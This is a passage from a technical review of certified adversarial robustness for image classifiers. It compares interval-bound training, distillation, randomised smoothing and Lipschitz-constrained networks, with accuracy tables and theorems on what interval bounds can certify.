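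The change gives the attacked margin a finite target. With the true label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If a teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best margin for the student is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. In the earlier example, with an attacked margin of 2, the slope of the attack term would fall from 0.11 to 0.02, while the slope of the IBP term would stay at 0.10, so training would mainly improve the bound.

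Melis and colleagues varied the teacher and its input on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Attacked accuracy here is under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks:

| Version | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.85% |
| Ordinarily trained teacher | 53.31% | 36.34% | 35.37% |
| Teacher also sees the attacked image | 51.79% | 35.84% | 35.03% |
| CC-IBP, without a teacher | 53.80% | 35.57% | 34.80% |

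An adversarially trained teacher works best, and its input should be the unaltered image. But even an ordinarily trained teacher gave higher certified accuracy than CC-IBP, so part of the gain may come from replacing hard labels with probabilities. The differences between methods are also small. Over three runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90 points.

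Another ablation removed the IBP term to test what distillation transfers by itself. When the student imitated the teacher only on unaltered images, its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. When the student was instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities while under attack, its accuracy rose to 73.62%. With the full method, certified accuracy at 8/255 varied only from 35.21% to 35.84% across teachers adversarially trained in different ways.

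The weight on IBP, α, mattered much more. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering α from 0.05 steadily raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT, which distills probabilities, with CC-Dist, which distills features, using the same teacher, code and verifier for both. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%) and CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy (81.04% against 79.21%). The 5.4-point gap in certified accuracy probably overstates the advantage of distilling probabilities, because both methods ran with settings chosen for AD-CERT. With his own settings and teacher, De Palma had certified more than 64% with CC-Dist, less than one point below AD-CERT's result.

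## How much accuracy a certificate costs

A certified network usually classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than an ordinary one. Part of the loss comes from making the network resist perturbations, and part from making that resistance provable. In the ImageNet results of Gowal and colleagues, the error on unaltered images was 48.84% after ordinary training, 51.52% after adversarial training and 84.04% after IBP training. By this rough measure, robustness to attacks added 2.68 percentage points of error and provability added another 32.52.

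The split is not exact, because the two networks differ in robustness as well as in whether they have a proof. The adversarially trained network withstood PGD on more than three times as many images as the IBP-trained one, so IBP training gave up robustness as well as clean accuracy. The 32.52 points therefore do not measure the accuracy lost by adding a proof at a fixed level of robustness. PGD may also have missed adversarial examples, in which case the network gained less robustness for the 2.68 points than its PGD results indicate.

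How much of the accuracy loss is due to robustness also depends on the type of adversarial training. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with PGD and with EDAC, a later method meant to make robustness generalize better to new images. The clean accuracies were almost equal, at 78.71% and 78.95%, but the accuracies under AutoAttack were 35.93% and 42.48%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher at this radius had a clean accuracy of 73.55% and an accuracy under attack of 41.99%. Ordinary training of the same network gives 91.27%, so the loss due to robustness is about 12 points if measured with EDAC and about 18 if measured with the teacher.

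Adversarial training does not always produce a more robust network than certified training does. In their study of empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues found that at large radii on CIFAR-10, networks trained with IBP alone were more accurate under attack than networks trained on ten-step PGD. These experiments used shallower networks and longer training. Adversarial training with a single-step attack can also fail through "catastrophic overfitting", where the network still resists the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero.

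### Current figures

The table below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Unmarked rows are from CTBENCH. Rows marked "retuned" are from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods. They list two results per method and comparison, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The CC-Dist and AD-CERT rows are from the comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The last two rows give clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, because adversarially trained networks have almost no certificates.

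| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (clean only) | 99.50 | 99.50 | 91.27 | 91.27 | 47.96 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, retuned | – | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
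| CROWN-IBP, retuned | – | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| SABR, retuned | – | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
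| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | – | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| PGD (clean / attacked) | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 46.78 / 33.16 |
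| EDAC (clean / attacked) | 99.58 / 98.95 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 46.79 / 33.16 |

The sources use different verifiers and tuning procedures, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The table covers only ReLU networks. SortNet, a different architecture with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above every entry in that column, but only 56.94% at 2/255.

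With PGD training as the dividing line and AD-CERT as the certified method, the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points, splits as follows:

| Data and ε | From ordinary to PGD training | From PGD training to AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.60 | 9.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.56 | 25.02 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.18 | 6.72 |

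Requiring robustness to be provable accounts for most of the accuracy loss in every row. The total loss is less than one percentage point on MNIST but more than 37 points on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius.

The best certified accuracies are closer to the best accuracies under attack than the clean accuracies might suggest. The difference is 0.4 points on MNIST at 0.1, 1.0 on MNIST at 0.3, 7.3 and 6.6 on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 on TinyImageNet. On MNIST at 0.3, several networks have a higher certified accuracy than the PGD-trained network has under attack. The differences in true robust accuracy may be even smaller.

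These comparisons hold the network fixed, which favours certified training because adversarial training also works on larger networks. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) reported that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was above 50%, while the best certified accuracy they knew of at 8/255 was 32.04%.

A better verifier could certify only a few more images for networks produced by certified training. At 2/255, the CTBENCH network trained with IBP had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an attacked accuracy of 56.10%. For MTL-IBP, the figures were 64.41% and 67.69%. Even a perfect verifier could therefore add at most 0.11 points for IBP and 3.28 for MTL-IBP.

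Mao and colleagues give the certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks as approximately zero because their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those images were a random sample, the certified accuracy could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. De Palma's figure of 1.2% for a teacher at 2/255 is better evidence that certificates for such networks are rare, because it comes from 500 images.

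### Moving along the trade-off

The AD-CERT results on TinyImageNet showed that lowering α, the weight on the IBP term, improves both clean and certified accuracy until α reaches the value that gives the most certificates. Below that value, each further gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of certified accuracy.

The size of the box in SABR acts in much the same way, and in a network made only of affine layers the two controls are identical. Let M be the margin against a single rival at the original image, r the most that a permitted change can lower it, and ρ the radius that IBP computes for it. The margin is then M − r at the worst input, and IBP's lower bound is M − ρ. SABR moves the centre of its box a fraction 1 − λ of the way to the adversarial example, where the margin is M − (1 − λ)r. IBP then subtracts λρ for the smaller box, which gives

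M − (1 − λ)r − λρ = (1 − λ)(M − r) + λ(M − ρ).

The right-hand side is the mixed margin in CC-IBP with α = λ. For M = 3, r = 1, ρ = 21 and λ = 0.1, both methods give a margin of 0. In a ReLU network the two margins no longer match exactly, because a smaller box can also make fewer units unstable.

Training at a larger ε than the test radius teaches the network to withstand larger changes than the test includes. This leaves some slack at the test radius, which makes certificates easier to obtain, but it also restricts the network more. Kaulen and colleagues found that this scaling strongly affected the balance between standard and certified accuracy for SABR in all their main experiments. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, larger training radii gave higher certified accuracy. Enlarging only the attack radius shifts the emphasis of a mixed loss towards its adversarial part.

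The weight κ on the ordinary loss in IBP and CROWN-IBP controls the balance between accuracy and certified robustness. Later researchers had mostly stopped lowering κ gradually during training, but Kaulen and colleagues got better results by doing so again, often with larger values of κ and longer schedules. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best final weight on the tighter bound was high at radius 2/255 and almost zero at 8/255, which fits the earlier evidence that tight bounds help most at small radii.

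These settings interact, but tuning just one can give much of the benefit of tuning them all. Kaulen and colleagues started from published settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and varied only α, trying 20 values from 0.000001 to 1. With CROWN as the verifier, the results were competitive with those of their full search at both radii, though the full search could give better results at 2/255.

### Comparing whole curves

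Every method can trade between clean and certified accuracy, so a comparison of two single networks depends on the balance each team chose. Kaulen and colleagues object that these choices follow no common rule. The CTBENCH team tuned for certified accuracy alone, the MTL-IBP team tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most other teams did not say what they tuned for.

They propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominate.

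They found the fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. The search favours settings likely to enlarge the area the front dominates. Suppose this area is measured from 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy dominates an area of 20 × 20 = 400. Adding one with 82% clean and 55% certified accuracy enlarges the area by 2 × 15 = 30, although its certified accuracy is lower.

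The full procedure had four steps:

1. Run 100 trials from each of three random seeds, varying the learning rate, schedules, regularisation, attack settings and trade-off weights together.
2. Score each trained network by its clean accuracy and by the share of test images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN can certify.
3. Merge the three fronts and drop networks whose results are nearly identical.
4. Run α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

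The ranking changed most clearly for SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR in the original publications (80.11% and 63.24% against 79.24% and 62.84%) and again in CTBENCH. After the new search, one SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, beating an MTL-IBP network with 79.95% and 63.99%. Both methods contribute to the combined front, with SABR ahead at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly ahead on certified accuracy.

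Retuning also improved CROWN-IBP a great deal at this radius. In CTBENCH, it was only about one point better than IBP in certified accuracy and level with it in clean accuracy. The retuned versions differ by about five points in certified accuracy and seven in clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised SABR's clean accuracy by ten points and its certified accuracy by almost eight. SABR had been behind STAPS and CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy, and the retuned network is well ahead of both. It is also slightly better on both measures than AD-CERT, whose developers had claimed the best certified accuracy on that dataset.

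At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since IBP. They call IBP state of the art there for users who want high clean accuracy. In the individual results they list, however, MTL-IBP beats IBP on both clean accuracy (54.18% to 52.59%) and certified accuracy (35.27% to 35.09%), so their claim must rest on other points of the fronts. It is safer to conclude that the methods perform about equally, as they also do on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the table.

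The search trained each candidate only once, so lucky runs could enter the front. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as meaningful only if it exceeds 0.5 points, and MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 is only 0.10 points. Step 2 also uses fast verifiers to predict what branch and bound will certify. Across the networks on each front, the rank correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.76, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the search may have discarded some of that method's best networks.

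Most studies tune on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues followed that practice. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At 2/255, every front from the repeat search was worse than the one tuned on test images, and at 8/255 almost every point was. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well certified training generalises. If the networks in the repeat search trained on only the remaining four-fifths of the images, part of the drop would come from having less data. Even so, the figures in the table probably overestimate performance on new images.

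Such comparisons need a lot of computation, mostly for verification. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing the fronts.

### What interval bounds allow in principle

The trade-off curves describe the networks that training has found so far. Whether better ones exist is a mathematical question, and a 2019 result by Baader and colleagues is encouraging. They proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are almost exact on every box in that set. If f ranges from l to u on a box, IBP's interval for the network lies within [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ].

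The theorem applies to any trained classifier, because the classifier's outputs are continuous. Define a class's lead as its logit minus the highest of the other logits. If the classifier gets an image right throughout the perturbation set, the true class's lead stays above some positive number γ, and every other class's lead stays below −γ. Applying the theorem to the leads with δ smaller than γ gives a network that IBP can certify on that image. Because a test set is finite, one δ can be small enough for all its robust images. So there is an equally accurate network that IBP alone can certify wherever an exact verifier could certify the original.

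A simple ramp shows how a change of weights can make interval bounds exact. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives it the interval [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The nested form

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

computes the same function, but each ReLU cuts off one side of the interval, and IBP returns the true range, [0, 1].

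The proof constructs a network by adding up many clipped pieces placed on a grid over the input space. With ten grid points per pixel, the grid for an MNIST image would have 10^784 points. Baader and colleagues do not establish how large the network has to be or how hard it is to find by training.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in another. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1. They prove that there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which IBP can certify all three points at every radius below 1.

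The regions meet at −1 and 1. A network that is robust at all these radii is positive between those points and negative just outside them, so by continuity it outputs exactly 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, IBP's interval for some slightly smaller box between them also contains that output. Some box strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore has an interval containing 0, so IBP cannot certify the middle point at that box's radius.

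The two theorems are compatible because the 2021 result demands one network for all radii below 1, whereas the 2019 result allows a different network for each. A network that works up to 0.99 is easy to write down:

f(x) = 1 − s(x) − s(−x), where s(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.99)).

The function s is 0 up to 0.99 and climbs to 2 at 1.01. At radius 0.99, IBP computes exactly 1 around the middle point and exactly −1 around the other two, so it certifies all three. At radius 0.995, the true minimum around the middle point is 0.5, but IBP computes its bound as if s(x) and s(−x) could both be 0.5 at once. This gives a lower bound of 0, which is too low to certify the point. A steeper climb moves the radius where IBP starts to fail closer to 1 but doesn't remove the failure.

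The theorem by Mirman and colleagues concerns certificates that extend all the way to the midpoint between classes. A benchmark fixes ε in advance, and if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the theorem does not rule out IBP certifying all of them. They present the theorem as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but the proof does not fully support that.

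Their other theorem does not require certification at every radius, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. When the points are 2 apart and their classes alternate, IBP cannot certify any such network at radius α on 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). For α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. Networks with one hidden layer can be robust on these points, but IBP cannot prove it. This does not contradict the 2019 theorem either, because that theorem allows more layers, and the example above already has two.

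*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines whether tighter relaxations remove such limits. It considers continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, and studies which of them have at least one ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every input box. With a single input, IBP can be exact for all monotone functions of this kind. CROWN and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for all convex ones, and relaxations that treat several ReLUs jointly can be exact for every function of this kind.

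With two or more inputs, the answer changes sharply. No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be exact for even the maximum of two numbers, whatever network computes it. In the usual form,

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y),

with both inputs between 0 and 1, the true upper limit is 1. IBP gives 2. The triangle's upper line gives y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when x and y are both 1. Other networks can do better on this box, but none is exact on all boxes.

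This result does not conflict with the 2019 theorem, because that theorem allows an error δ. Some network has interval bounds for the maximum that are within 0.001 of the exact ones on every box in a bounded region, but no network's bounds are exact on every box. Certification needs only the correct sign of the margin, so a small enough error does no harm. The 2023 result is therefore a weak reason to expect a loss of certified accuracy. It may matter more for networks of limited size, since the networks in the 2019 theorem need extra units to make the error small.

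### Representation, optimisation and data

A loss of accuracy could come from what networks can represent, what training can find, or the data. The theorems concern representation. They rule out exact bounds in some cases, but they don't rule out nearly exact bounds for networks of unlimited size. Representation may still limit accuracy at a fixed size, because exact interval bounds restrict the signs of the weights and so require more units.

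In the evaluation study, SABR's large gains on TinyImageNet came from retuning alone, with the same architecture and the same type of loss, so poor settings caused much of the earlier drop in accuracy on that dataset. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations could give further gains, because they give exact bounds for many more sets of weights. Training would first have to overcome the jumps and sensitivity in the losses these relaxations produce.

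The data limit how much robustness any defence can achieve. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, some input lies in both perturbation sets, and no classifier can be robust on both images. Even where a robust classifier exists, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 may not contain enough information to find it. Accuracy under attack does not measure how much robustness the data permit, because it is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the network tested.

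SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 proves that some continuous classifier is correct and robust on at least that share of the test images. By the 2019 theorem, there is a ReLU network that IBP can certify on the same images, with the same clean accuracy of 54.84%. Neither the data nor interval bounds as such can therefore explain why the ReLU networks in the table all stop at about 36% certified accuracy, so the cause must be their size or their training. Doubling the width did not help IBP at this radius, which suggests that the cause is training, but the network in the theorem could be far larger than any that researchers have tried.

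## Other routes to a certificate, and what no certificate covers

Wicker and colleagues were using interval and linear bounds when they claimed that only certified training gives non-vacuous bounds for high-dimensional inputs. Those bounds become looser from layer to layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's predictions.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new one, g, from its answers to noisy copies of the input:

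g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + δ) = c is highest.

Each coordinate of the noise δ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most likely class with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer after any change to x that is shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

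Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The length of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. A change of length 1 could move one coordinate from 0 to 1, or 1,000 coordinates by 8 brightness steps each.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. In the two-class case, moving x by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to class A, the probability of A falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. It falls to Φ(1.28 − s/σ), which is 68% at s = 0.2 and 50% at the radius, s = 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone.

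The formula holds for every base classifier, but an ordinarily trained one usually gives a low p_A because the noise is far larger than the changes being certified. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97. Ordinary training includes no images this noisy. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed an unchanged pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its clean accuracy fell to 12%, and its certified accuracy was 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 9% clean accuracy and a vacuous 3% certified accuracy at the same radius. A tighter bound could not have helped much, because the smoothed classifiers were themselves inaccurate.

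Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images instead, and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Their training loss includes neither a robustness bound nor an adversarial attack.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Salman and colleagues left the classifier alone and placed a second network in front of it to remove the noise:

f(x + δ) = classifier(denoiser(x + δ)).

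The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are just another base classifier. The denoiser was trained partly to restore the original image and partly to preserve the label that the classifier gave it. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Training the denoiser without access to the classifier's internals still gave 31%, and made it possible to apply the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

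Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) trained no networks for their main results in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Their denoiser was a published diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. They ran it for only one step, at the noise level that matched σ, because repeated steps tended to add false details that caused the classifier to make mistakes. With a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier, they certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. At a radius of 3 they certified only 13.1%, below the best earlier results, and they suspect that the denoiser also adds false details when the noise is heavy.

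Diffusion models turned out to be better denoisers than networks trained for one noise level. In a CIFAR-10 test at noise level σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images from a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% accurate on images from one trained on the full range of levels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers with diffusion denoisers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that this approach still requires training on noise, because the denoiser has to be trained.

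An ℓ2 certificate also covers a smaller ℓ∞ ball, which allows a rough comparison with interval methods. Changing each of d coordinates by ε gives a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates, ε = 2/255 gives a length of 0.43, so a certificate at radius 0.5 covers it. After fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 91.2% clean accuracy. AD-CERT reached about 65% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 79% clean accuracy. Pretraining on other images gave the smoothed classifier an advantage, but a version trained without those images still reached 63.8% certified and 85.9% clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and the certified accuracy of smoothing was already down to about 36% at radius 1.0.

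### The price of smoothing

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The pretrained network has no guarantee when run without the noise and the vote, and it may be as fragile as before.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used a lower confidence limit estimated from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which gave each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is at most 3.81σ. For σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.95. With this noise level, Carlini and colleagues certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0, which is above the cap. Certifying even one image at 1.0 would have taken more than 200,000 copies, all given the same label, however robust the classifier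 was.

Certifying an image takes a lot of computation. One ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, and at that rate one graphics processor would need 14 days to process 100,000 copies of each of the 10,000 test images. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but g abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies of each and on 1% with 10,000, and an attacker can push an image towards a close vote.

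Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even a 0.1% error rate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples. But reducing the chance of error to one in a million with the same 100,000 samples lowers the cap on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, which weakens the second point. Their objection to the amount of computation smoothing requires is harder to answer.

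### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance s never moves its vector of logits by more than L · s. A margin M between the top two logits then certifies the ℓ2 radius

M / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because one logit can rise while the other falls. With L = 1, a margin of 3.1 certifies a radius of 2.19.

Every network made of affine layers and ReLUs has such a constant, with an upper limit that is easy to compute. The constant for an affine layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid L for the whole network. For wide square layers with Kaiming weights, each norm is close to 2√2, or 2.83. With ten layers, the product is about 33,000, so a margin of 3.1 certifies a radius of 0.00007, about a sixtieth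 of one brightness step in one pixel. Training changes the norms, but *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the product as typically far too pessimistic for trained networks too.

Multiplying the layers' norms assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. If one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂, the two together leave the input unchanged. The product of their norms is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

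A better estimate would not be enough for many ordinary networks, because the networks themselves are sensitive. *Lipschitz Thinking* measures the margin of a standard CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-56, as one image moves towards the decision boundary. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero over a distance of about 0.07, so any valid L for this network must be at least about 103. A network built with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

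For a chain of orthogonal matrices, the product of the layer norms equals the true Lipschitz constant. Each matrix preserves ℓ2 distances, so its norm is 1, and the constant of the whole chain is also exactly 1. These rotations and reflections widen interval boxes, but they map an ℓ2 ball to a ball of the same size.

A penalty in the loss can push weights towards orthogonality, but only approximately. Most designs instead compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ freely. Hu and colleagues avoid this extra computation in every pass by starting with orthogonal matrices and multiplying them by small rotations at each training step. They also replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, which only reorder values, and replace ReLUs with absolute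 values on three quarters of the channels.

None of this makes the margins large. Training has to do that, typically with a loss such as

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

which is zero only when the image is correctly classified and certified at ε. This loss contains the certificate, so Lipschitz-constrained networks are a form of certified training, and their success supports the claim of Wicker and colleagues.

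### The present scale

The largest network that Hu and colleagues trained has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and, with separate training, 22.4% at a radius of 1. These certificates are deterministic, and each takes one run of the network. The strongest earlier result at the smaller radius came from BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Hu and colleagues describe their gain at that radius as 3 points, but BRONet came within half a point of their result when trained with additional generated images.

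The ImageNet results, as clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy in per cent, compare as follows:

| Classifier | ℓ2 radius 0.14 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, ordinary network | – | 12 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Smoothed, custom denoiser | – | 60 / 33 | 38 / 14 |
| Smoothed, trained on noise | – | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 |
| Smoothed, diffusion denoiser | – | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 |
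| BRONet, with generated images | 52.3 / 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 57.0 / 41.2 | – | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, but at a radius of 1 it certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network. The LipNeXt network is also more than six times as large as the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used, which has a clean accuracy of 88.6% without smoothing.

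Larger networks may narrow the gap. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to fit into this approach. Their attention layers replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and compute the weights from products of the items themselves. Take two items that are single numbers, x and b, with all the layer's own weights set to 1. The output for the first item is

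(e^(x²) · x + e^(xb) · b) / (e^(x²) + e^(xb)),

and its slope at x = 0 is 1/2 + b²/4. This is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, so no single L works for all inputs. On a bounded set of inputs a constant does exist, though it may be very large. Researchers have designed attention layers with a fixed constant, but *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that no transformer "has been certified at radii comparable to the convolutional models".

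That statement concerns deterministic certificates. Useful statistical certificates for transformers have existed since 2022, when Carlini and colleagues smoothed image transformer classifiers.

For text, *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds how much a classifier's output can change with each insertion, deletion or substitution in the input. One run of the network can certify that the label will stay the same for up to a certain number of edits. This kind of certificate covers a classifier's label, which is much simpler than the open-ended text a language model writes. Small edits can also change the correct label. Adding "not" to "the film was good" inserts only one word, but a classifier that ignored it would be wrong.

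### What remains of the claim

Useful certificates do not always require certified training. Carlini and colleagues obtained them on full-size ImageNet photographs using a classifier and a denoiser, both trained without bounds or attacks. Exact and semidefinite verifiers had already certified most test images for some small, adversarially trained MNIST networks.

The claim holds up much better for the type of bound Wicker and colleagues used. In the published comparisons on images at standard radii, interval bounds gave useful certificates only when training had tightened them, and the product of layer norms did so only when the architecture and loss kept it small. Stronger deterministic verifiers can give useful certificates for small networks without such training, but no one has shown this at ImageNet scale. A better verifier could still overturn this narrower claim.

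### What a certificate leaves unproved

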